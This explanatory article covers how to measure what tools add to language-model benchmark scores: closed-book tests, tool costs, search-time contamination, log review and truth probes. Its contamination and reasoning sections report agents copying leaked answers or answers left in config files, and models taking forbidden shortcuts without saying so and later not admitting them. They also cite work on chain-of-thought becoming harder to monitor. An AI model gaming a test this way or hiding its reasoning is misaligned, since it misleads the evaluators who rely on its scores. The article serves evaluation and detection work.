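Another way to separate memory from search is to ask about things the model can't have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* includes a benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the designers left out widely reported events. Annotators checked that no older page could supply the recent facts, and discarded questions that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

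As intended, every model scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With search, the average score over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, while the same 11 models scored 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the models' lower scores on the new set are probably not due to harder questions.

On BrowseComp, models finished a noticeable cluster of questions after very few searches, as we would expect if they already suspected the answer and searched to check it. That cluster largely disappeared on the new questions. This seems to be better evidence of such checking than the blocked-search test, because the search engine worked normally for both sets of questions.

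The study's results don't fully support some of its other conclusions. It describes the drop in scores from BrowseComp as roughly 25–40 points, but the drops it reports range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. It also suggests that the models whose scores were most inflated by memory fell furthest. But GLM 5.1 fell 34.1 points and MiniMax M2.5 fell 32.4, even though GLM's closed-book score was only about half of MiniMax's.

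The rankings shifted between the two tests. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions. The rank correlation between the tests was still 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. With only 11 models, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark like this also goes out of date quickly. Newer models will train on text from 2026, so evaluators need to repeat the closed-book check for each model and replace the questions once a model starts answering them correctly without tools.

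### When tools lower the score

Tools can make a model's score worse. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, the model starts from one scientific paper and has to follow citations, read sections of other papers and choose among four answers. It has seven tools, a limit of 20 exchanges and 200,000 tokens, and a budget of 30 points, of which reading a section costs five. A run that hits a limit before answering counts as wrong. Of 19 models, 16 did better with the tools than without them and three did worse. The table gives those three, with two others for comparison:

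| Model | Without tools | With tools | Lift (points) | Runs with no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% | +38.1 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 24.5% | 23.6% | −0.9 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.3% | 54.7% | −2.6 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9% | 13.3% | −5.6 | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored lower with tools because it ran out of tokens in nearly a third of its runs, not because it lost knowledge. About 79% of the answers it did give were correct, although those may have been the easier questions. Gemma 4 26B-A4B had a similar problem, but its loss was only about nine questions out of 1,011, too few to mean much. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered, but in 45% of its runs it never opened the text of any paper.

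Negative lifts like these are useful evidence about the deployed system, but very weak evidence about what the model believes. To find out whether tool returns changed the model's beliefs, an evaluator should report unfinished runs separately or repeat the test with looser limits.

The closed-book baseline can mislead too. Ten of the 19 models scored below 25% without tools, which is worse than chance. The designers had given each question a wrong option written to sound plausible to someone who hadn't read the papers, and many models seem to have chosen it. Kimi K2.5 rose from 12.1% to 44.1% with tools, so some of its 32-point gain probably came from no longer choosing that option.

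The same benchmark shows that removing a single tool can be hard to interpret, because the result measures what that tool adds to the tools that remain. Removing keyword search alone lowered three models' scores by 3.1, 10.0 and 3.2 points, while removing all the tools lowered them by 33–38 points. Without keyword search, the models could still reach most papers by following references, so the smaller drops don't mean that keyword search is nearly useless.

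### The tool-use tax

Some of the cost of tools comes from the procedure for calling them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this the "tool-use tax" and try to measure it by adding the parts of a tool system in sequence. They tested three small or older models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, after adding distracting sentences to most of the questions:

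| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls that return a placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

The calculator's total effect is the sum of three steps. GPT-4.1-mini lost 4.0 points from the format and another 37.9 from calling a tool that returned only a placeholder, then gained 27.8 from restoring the real calculator. The net effect was a loss of 14.1 points.

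The calculator did very little for these models that they couldn't do themselves. GPT-4.1-mini answered 780 questions correctly with the working calculator but incorrectly with the placeholder, and it solved 744 of those (95%) with no tools. An evaluator who compared only the two tool conditions would greatly overestimate the calculator's contribution.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 37.9-point loss to the calling procedure, but the placeholder probably caused some of it. A calculator that returns nothing useful can cause errors when a model waits for a result or builds on a meaningless one. Restoring the calculator then removes those errors. The net loss of 14.1 points is reliable, but how much the procedure and the calculation each contributed to it depends on what the placeholder returned.

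The distracting sentences don't explain the loss either, although the study presents its results as a finding about distraction. On the original questions, which don't contain those sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with them, a slightly larger gap than the overall one. The other two models show the same pattern.

Even with a calculator that returned the correct final answer on every call, GPT-4.1-mini still got nearly 18% of the questions wrong, so it must sometimes have failed to call the tool or to pass on what it received. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, tools lowered the three models' scores by only 0.6–2.5 points. The loss from using tools therefore varies a great deal with the task, and it may well be smaller for current models, which have had much more training with tools.

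### The same model with another search engine

Changing the search provider tests how much a result depends on one search engine. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 hard questions three times, with the same instructions and software for opening pages, changing only the search provider. The model got 25 questions right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl.

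The totals were nearly equal, but the model answered different questions correctly with each provider. It got 10 questions right with all three, 12 with exactly two and 22 with only one, so it solved 44 with at least one provider. When the model fails a question with one search engine, it may therefore still be able to answer it with another.

The difference cannot all be attributed to the providers, however, because repeated runs of one system also tend to solve somewhat different questions, and Selvam and Ghosh did not run the same provider twice. They reduced this variation by setting the model's randomness to zero, but live search results and small variations in computation can still change a run. Their sample was also small, and the 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine questions in Brave's favour to nine in Tavily's, so the providers may not be equally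 good.

The providers differed more clearly in the evidence they gave the model. Brave's search results contained enough to answer 30 of the questions before the model opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the other providers, although Brave also returned more text. This didn't lead to more correct answers. With each provider, the model got more than 50 questions wrong even though the text of the right answer appeared in what it had retrieved. Some of those matches will have been incidental, but the result fits *LiveBrowseComp*'s finding that models often fail to use evidence they have found.

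Another comparison did find a gap in the totals. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), one agent scored 57.0% with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The likely reason is that Tavily used a language model to write an answer to each query from the pages it found, so the agent was partly reading another model's answer. Selvam and Ghosh turned that feature off. Evaluators should check whether a search tool contains a second model, because the tool lift will include that model's work.

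### Better answers with worse reasoning

Tool lift measures only final answers, but tools can also change how a model reaches them. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without the ability to run Python. They chose problems for which code helps but does not supply the whole solution. If a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, for example, a program can find the right number by trying thousands of cases, but this doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

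This failure, called "Tool-Induced Myopia", occurs when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with Python, and o4-mini gained 19.3 points. Among solutions with correct final answers, however, the models left out 48.8% of the reference solution's steps with Python, up from 46.2% without it. The average score from a separate model that grades individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%.

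They also asked GPT-5 to compare each model's solutions with and without tools and choose the one with fewer errors. On average, it preferred the solutions without tools only slightly more often, 52.4% of the time. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary from Megagon Labs, the company behind the research, highlights a much larger difference, with models winning up to 41.5% more often without tools. This matches GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without tools and 41.4% with them. That gap of 17.2 percentage points is the largest in favor of solutions without tools among the seven models.

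GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with tools for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models with the largest gains in accuracy, so better answers did not always come with worse reasoning. The measures conflict for Claude Opus 4, whose step-by-step score fell from 77.9% to 57.8% although its tool-assisted solutions won 58.6% of the comparisons. Counting missing steps can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference.

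Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a wider gap in reasoning quality when models made more tool calls. Harder problems probably prompt more calls, so this doesn't show that each extra call does harm. They also read the solutions that their measures marked as most suspicious and found the failure in 54.3% of them. This result supports the measures, but it isn't an estimate of how common the failure is among all solutions.

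A one-sentence instruction to treat code results "only as helpful hints" improved GPT-4.1's reasoning. GPT-5 rated the new solutions better than GPT-4.1's ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it achieved without tools. Much of its small accuracy gain from tools therefore seems to have depended on using code in place of reasoning. A correct answer obtained this way shows that the model and its tools together can find the number, but it is poor evidence that the model could justify the answer or would stick to it without the program's output.

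### What removing a tool cannot settle

Taking away a tool changes the prompt as well as the information available to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B lost 12.8 points when they imposed the tool-calling format without providing any tools. A simple comparison between no tools and full tools would have attributed that loss to the calculator. Keeping the tool descriptions in both conditions removes this difference, but the descriptions then influence the closed-book run too.

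Removing tools also changes how much work the model does. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three systems for operating websites, each with and without a library of ready-made shortcuts. The shortcuts generally increased the number of tokens the agents used, and only one of the three systems needed fewer steps with them. More text gives a model more computation, and Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can improve recall. An evaluator can give both conditions the same token budget, but a model without tools may stop early and leave most of it unused. The condition in which tools return irrelevant text controls for length better, provided that the text doesn't distract the model.

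Training is the hardest part to control for. *REDSearcher* trains its agents on many successful searches and then uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, wherever the answer came from. Searching to confirm a remembered answer therefore earns the same reward as finding one the model didn't know, and a model could learn either habit.

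Removing search from such a model puts it in a situation that was rare in its recent training. It may plan searches it can't run, decline to answer, or guess less carefully than usual. A low closed-book score could therefore reflect a lack of knowledge or a learned habit of searching before committing to an answer. Changing the tools again won't reveal which, because the habit and the knowledge are in the same weights.

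## Checking whether an answer was copied from a leaked test

Tool lift can also include answers that a model copied from the test. This can happen through search-time contamination, which occurs when a search during a test finds the test's questions or answers online.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers can give them without tools, so its closed-book score rises, and its score with tools usually rises too. Search-time contamination inflates only the score with tools, which makes the tool lift look larger than it is.

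Writing new questions after a model's training ends keeps them out of its training data, but it doesn't prevent search-time contamination. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that a model can find leaked answers even to a test published after its release. In its own logs, CAISI found that a few agents had looked up published solutions. Cutting off the web doesn't rule out copying, because CAISI also found that agents had discovered an answer accidentally left in a task's configuration file.

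### Scale AI's study of three benchmarks

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The study counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its web address. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets.

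The study gives an overall rate of about 3%, but the rate varied by benchmark. It was 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for all three agents, 1.9–4.2% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others. That gap alone doesn't show that copying helped, because the contaminated questions may have been easier. Han and colleagues got much better evidence by running the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, which lowered accuracy by about 15% (apparently percentage points). On GPQA, accuracy had been no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, yet blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them.

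The contamination check was crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which would include a dataset with "athletes" in its name. It also missed every leak on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so the contamination rates may be a poor measure of how often those agents found leaked answers.

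Han and colleagues also ran the benchmarks with different limits on search:

- With no search at all, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell a long way. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on the first and more than doubled it on the second.
- With only Hugging Face blocked, scores on those two benchmarks fell modestly, by far less than they did without search.
- With only Hugging Face allowed, scores stayed well below those from a search of pages older than the benchmark.
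- With search limited to those older pages, scores were lower than with normal search but well above those with no search.

GPQA scores barely changed under any of these limits, so the agents seem to have answered most of its questions from memory or by reasoning.

The results with the date limit suggest that pages published after a benchmark's release help agents answer it. Some of those pages may copy or discuss the test, but others may be ordinary new material on the subject. The filter also relied on dates in the pages' metadata, which are sometimes missing.

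### How far a 3% leak can move a score

If a share *s* of the questions is contaminated, and the leak raises accuracy on those questions by *d* percentage points, the overall score rises by *s* × *d*. If *s* = 0.03 and *d* = 15, the score rises by 0.45 percentage points, or about 11 questions on a test of 2,500.

A 3% leak can raise a score by at most 3 points, and only if the model gets every contaminated question right with the leak and wrong without it. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. To produce that lead, a 3% leak would have to raise accuracy on the contaminated questions by 73 points. A leak of the size they measured could change the order of two models with very close scores, but it would explain little of an 8- or 13-point gain from tools.

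### Which leaks raise the score

A search can turn up a page connected with a test without revealing any answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types of contamination:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or a question bank.
- **Question-context leakage:** a page contains the question's wording, or the specific passage behind it, but not the answer.
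- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and its answer.

They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They identified the first type by matching patterns in page addresses and the second by measuring overlap between the question and the page. For the third, they used a language model to judge whether the page contained the exact question and its answer. Human checks found that 95–100% of the answer leaks the model flagged were real. On the one benchmark where people also looked for missed leaks, the model had caught 83% of them.

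Metadata leakage had no consistent effect. The agent did better on the affected questions in four benchmarks and worse in two. The patterns used to detect it included words as common as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could have counted as leakage.

Question-context leakage didn't consistently help either. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent got 61.7% right when it found the context without the answer, compared with 87.3% overall. Perhaps agents search for a question's exact wording when they are stuck. This type of leakage arguably shouldn't always count as contamination, since we often want a research agent to find the article behind a question.

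Finding the answer clearly did help. The table shows how the agent did on questions with an explicit answer leak. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how much the overall score falls if we leave those questions out:

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those questions | Fall in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 94.9% | 2.5 |
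| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 3 of 149 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 88.9% | 0.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 73.9% | 0.3 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 42 of 544 | 97.6% | 0.2 |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 97.1% | 0.2 |

These drops are only rough estimates of the inflation, because the questions with leaked answers may be easier or harder than the rest. Search raised the agent's score on MedMCQA by 14.9 points, so copying probably explains some, but not most, of that gain.

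Wang and colleagues give a higher figure, an inflation of up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. But the two scores cover different sets of questions. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so copying those answers can have added at most 2.0 points.

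A high rate of leakage can also have almost no effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could have gained very little from copying.

The leakage rate also depends on what the agent can search. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical abstracts that Valyu can search, the study reports a leakage rate of 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 questions in another.

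### Checking the logs

An evaluator can look for copied answers as follows:

1. Store every query and every tool return in full, with the address of each page. A list of the sources cited in the final answer isn't enough, because the model may have copied from a page it didn't cite.
2. Search the returns for the question's text and the answer. Wang and colleagues measure the longest stretch of text that the question and the page share, as a fraction of the question's length. The answer alone proves nothing, since any good biography of Marguerite Perey contains the word "francium". A page that has the test question followed by "francium" is a leak.
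3. Have other language models review the logs for copying that text matching would miss, such as a translated question, and have a person confirm what they flag.
4. Block the sources of the leaks, both in search results and in the tool that opens pages.
5. Rerun the flagged questions with the block in place. Rerun some unflagged questions too, to see how many answers change by chance.
6. Report the original score and the corrected one, with the number of flagged answers and the rule for handling them.

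For step 3, CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the full log, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag, and give a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence rating of at least 5. It found that reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution, and that it helped to start with reviewers that flagged too much.

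Blocking sources in advance is worthwhile, but no blocklist stays complete. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face have restricted access, but Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies from other users. Some of those users had removed the "canary string", a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

Testing can also create new leaks. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a finding from Anthropic that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages. An agent's queries can therefore leave traces of its work for later agents to find.

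### Correcting a published score

In 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check of the logs found answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. In the best single-agent run, the new check flagged answers to three more of the benchmark's 1,266 questions. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

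The check flagged 11 answers from a system of several agents. Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The system still solved 8 of the 11, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each run lost three correct answers, but the two corrections used different rules. For the multi-agent system, marking all 11 flagged answers wrong would have given a score of 85.94%, and leaving those questions out would have given 86.69%.

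Which rule to use depends on what the score is for. Marking a copied answer wrong discourages copying, but it understates the system's ability if the system could have solved the problem without copying. A rerun measures ability better, although one rerun is a small sample, and the system could have found another leak that the check missed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common.

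Anthropic made a similar correction to the same model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, from 53.1% to 53.0%, after finding three more cases. All these corrections are tiny, which is reassuring about the original scores, but they show that a careful first check can miss cases, so a clean log doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals copying. In one of Han and colleagues' logs, an agent compared its own answer with one from a leaked copy of Humanity's Last Exam and chose the leaked one. An explicit statement like that is strong evidence, but a model may also use a leaked page without mentioning it in its reasoning.

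The relevant reasoning may also be missing. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with extended reasoning switched off because the model scored better that way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often took forbidden shortcuts without reasoning about them in writing. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done.

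This problem is likely to get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

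*LiveBrowseComp* traced where search queries came from, but this kind of tracing is also limited because a model may not write out all its reasoning. The stored tool returns are more dependable because the software records them whatever the model writes. They show that the answer was available to copy, and a rerun without the leaked page shows whether the system can answer correctly without it. Even if it can, it may have copied the answer the first time.

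## Reading the model's answer from its activations

Questioning a model and checking its logs both rely on its input and output text. An evaluator with access to the weights can also examine the activations in between. This may help where the other methods are weakest, such as when a model refuses to give an answer it holds or repeats a search result that contradicts its memory.

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, in this case whether the model treats a statement as true. Outsiders can't probe a closed commercial model, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

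### How to build a probe

A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each. A probe takes one of these lists, the vector *x*, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. An evaluator can build one as follows:

1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a 2026 study of how training changes beliefs, used 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four datasets.
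2. Run each statement through the model and save the vector at one layer and one token. Most studies use the last token, because the model can draw on the whole statement by then.
3. Fit the probe on some of the statements.
4. Choose the layer using other statements, then test the probe on a third set that played no part in the fitting or the choice.
5. Freeze the probe and apply it to the statements of interest, such as "Marguerite Perey discovered francium".

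There are two common ways to do step 3. Logistic regression searches for the weights *w* that best separate true statements from false ones, and gives the score

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · (*x* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the average training vector and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference-of-means method needs no search. It subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

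*θ* = mean(*x* for true statements) − mean(*x* for false statements).

The score is then σ(*θ* · (*x* − *μ*)). Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, and true statements average (3, 1) while false ones average (1, 1). The direction *θ* is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. With equal numbers of true and false statements, *μ* is (2, 1). Subtracting *μ* from a new statement at (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 3). The dot product of this with *θ* is 1, so the score is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

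Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe can score well on statements like those it was trained on and still fail on other kinds, depending on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements. But those from layers 4 to 10 got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, probably because they had learned something about wording. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

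One way to reduce this problem is to score a claim in two forms. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, presented each sentence once as "correct" and once as "incorrect", and combined the two scores as

*p* = ½ × (1 − *p*(incorrect version) + *p*(correct version)).

If the claim about francium scores 0.90 in the "correct" version and 0.20 in the "incorrect" one, the combined reading is 0.85. A probe that gave high scores to everything would have a combined reading near 0.5.

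### Three readings around a tool call

The main difficulty in using probes to study tool use is that activations depend on all the text in the context. Once a tool return is in the context, a probe measures how far the model treats a statement as true given that text. A model that finds a good biography contradicting its memory should become less sure of that memory, so the reading should change. But a reading taken after the return doesn't show what the model believed before it.

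An evaluator therefore needs at least three readings:

- **Before the call**, when the context contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question.
- **After the real return.**
- **After an irrelevant return**, which comes from the same tool and has a similar length and format, but covers an unrelated subject.

Each time, the evaluator adds the same test statement to a copy of the conversation and reads the activations at its last token. Using copies keeps the test statement out of the model's actual run.

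In an invented example, the test statement is "Marguerite Perey discovered francium", and the search tool returns a false page that credits her with discovering radium. The probe reads 0.85 before the call, 0.40 after the false page and 0.80 after an irrelevant page.

If the probe is valid, the model leaned strongly towards francium before the search. The false page lowered the reading by 0.45, but an irrelevant page lowered it by only 0.05, so about 0.40 of the fall seems to come from the false page's content. If the irrelevant page had brought the reading down to 0.45, most of the fall would have come from adding text of any kind.

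The three numbers don't show that the model now believes the answer is radium. It may have become unsure of both answers, so the evaluator would have to probe the statement about radium too. The numbers also don't show that the model will answer "radium", which depends on its instructions and habits as well. The page hasn't changed the model's weights, so the reading should return to about 0.85 in a new conversation. A reading of 0.85 means 85% confidence only if the evaluator has checked that statements with such readings are true about 85% of the time.

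A single question is also not enough evidence. The evaluator should average the changes over many questions and check how much the readings vary when only the wording changes. It would help to include a tool return that mentions radium without crediting Perey with its discovery, because the word alone might change the reading.

### How strongly context moves a probe

Schouten and colleagues measured these effects in Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and in OLMo 7B, with and without instruction tuning. These models are now very old. Each test item had a premise *q* and a hypothesis *h*. For instance, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports the hypothesis that its shortest day is in December.

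They defined the premise effect as the reading for the hypothesis after the premise, minus the reading for the hypothesis alone:

PE = *p*(*h*; *q*) − *p*(*h*).

In the francium case, the tool return is the premise, so PE = 0.40 − 0.85 = −0.45. Five error scores then compare a probe's behaviour with what we would expect from a sensible reader:

| Score | Expected behaviour | What counts as an error |
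|---|---|---|
| SV | Support raises the reading and contradiction lowers it | A change in the wrong direction |
| E1 | Random characters make no difference | Any change |
| E2 | An unrelated premise makes no difference | Any change |
| E3 | The model takes the context at its word, so a denied premise counts as false | A denied premise still moves the reading the way an affirmed one does |
| E4 | The model relies on its own view of the premise, whatever the context claims | Any difference between affirming and denying the premise |

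E3 and E4 assume opposite behaviours, so no probe that responds to premises can avoid both errors. All the scores except SV are expressed as multiples of the premise effect, so an E2 score of 1 means that an unrelated premise moved the reading as much as the relevant one did. In the francium case, E2 is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

Real probes did much worse. Relevant premises moved the readings strongly and mostly in the expected direction, but the errors E1 and E2 were often close to 1 for probes trained on hypotheses without premises. Training the probes on examples that included premises reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. An evaluator who doesn't also test an irrelevant tool return could therefore mistake the effect of extra text for a change of belief.

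Irrelevant text can also change what models answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and others on six models. When the prompt contained a passage, relevant or not, in more than 60% of cases the models did not use the answer they had learned in training.

Choosing a different layer doesn't seem to solve the problem. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance and was unaffected by the premises. In the same study, the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo were more sensitive than those of the base version to whether the context affirmed or denied a premise. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more inclined to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict what it believes. If the same holds for newer assistants, they may treat tool outputs the same way.

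They tested whether the direction plays a causal part in the model's reasoning. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for an affirmed premise towards "false" and then took a reading for the hypothesis. Readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported, and rose for those it contradicted. So the direction seems to play some part in the inference. But this doesn't show that the model's answers would change, because they measured the effect along the same direction they had used for the shift.

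In newer models, the truth direction can also turn when text is added. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They subtracted the activations for a false completion from those for a true one, with and without context, and measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but never reached zero. Context that contradicted the model's memory turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. A probe trained without context may therefore point slightly the wrong way after a contradictory tool return, and this alone could lower its reading.

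Control facts can help detect this. If "The city of Paris is in France" still gets a high reading after the page about Perey, and a false statement about Paris still gets a low one, the probe has not simply stopped working. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of comparison in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They replayed role-playing conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Readings for basic science questions held roughly steady, but those for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

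The reversal happened even though the probe was trained partly on prompts telling the model that it was "opposite day", which should have made the probe less likely to follow whatever the model was about to say. A script written by a different model had a similar effect, so the model didn't need to have written the conversation itself. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues.

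Steady probe readings on control facts therefore rule out a general failure of the probe, but they don't show whether the model's belief about the topic has changed or it is only responding as if the false claim were true. How the software labels a tool's output may matter a lot. A useful test would present the same false page once as a search result and once as a quotation from a novel.

### Whether models hold more than they say

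Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer the best-known evidence that a model can hold answers it never writes. They define knowledge of a question as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

*K* = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of right–wrong pairs).

If a question has two acceptable ways to write the right answer and three wrong answers, they form six right-wrong pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly gives *K* = 0.83. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average *K* than any score computed from its output probabilities.

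They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was not among them. They trained a linear classifier on the activations for question-answer pairs and compared it with three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

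The classifier ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%, which would be the difference between a *K* of 0.50 and one of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An evaluator who relied on repeated closed-book questions would record that the model did not recall these answers.

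The 9% figure calls for caution because, on those questions, the right answer came from a dataset while the wrong ones were sampled from the model. The classifier might have picked up a difference other than correctness, such as whether a name was real or invented. It had also trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, while the output-based scores had no such training, so some of the gap may reflect what the classifier learned about the task.

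*Revealing economic facts* (2025) partly answers this objection. A linear model trained on only a few dozen labelled examples of the language model's activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers. The study also found gains on statistics for which the linear model had no labelled examples.

### How a weak baseline can look like hidden knowledge

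How much hidden knowledge a study finds depends on what it compares the activations with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA. They concluded that the models' activations contained a good deal of information about correctness that their outputs did not reflect.

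Much of the size of these gains may be due to the baseline, which was a form of cloze scoring. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that cloze scoring attaches each option to the question separately and picks the one with the best probability score, so the options never appear together in the prompt. Lettered scoring lists the options as A, B, C and D and picks the most probable letter. Under cloze scoring, a wrong option can win because its wording is more common, even if the model would have picked the right letter. A direction that beats cloze scoring may therefore recover only answers that the model would have given to a better-designed question.

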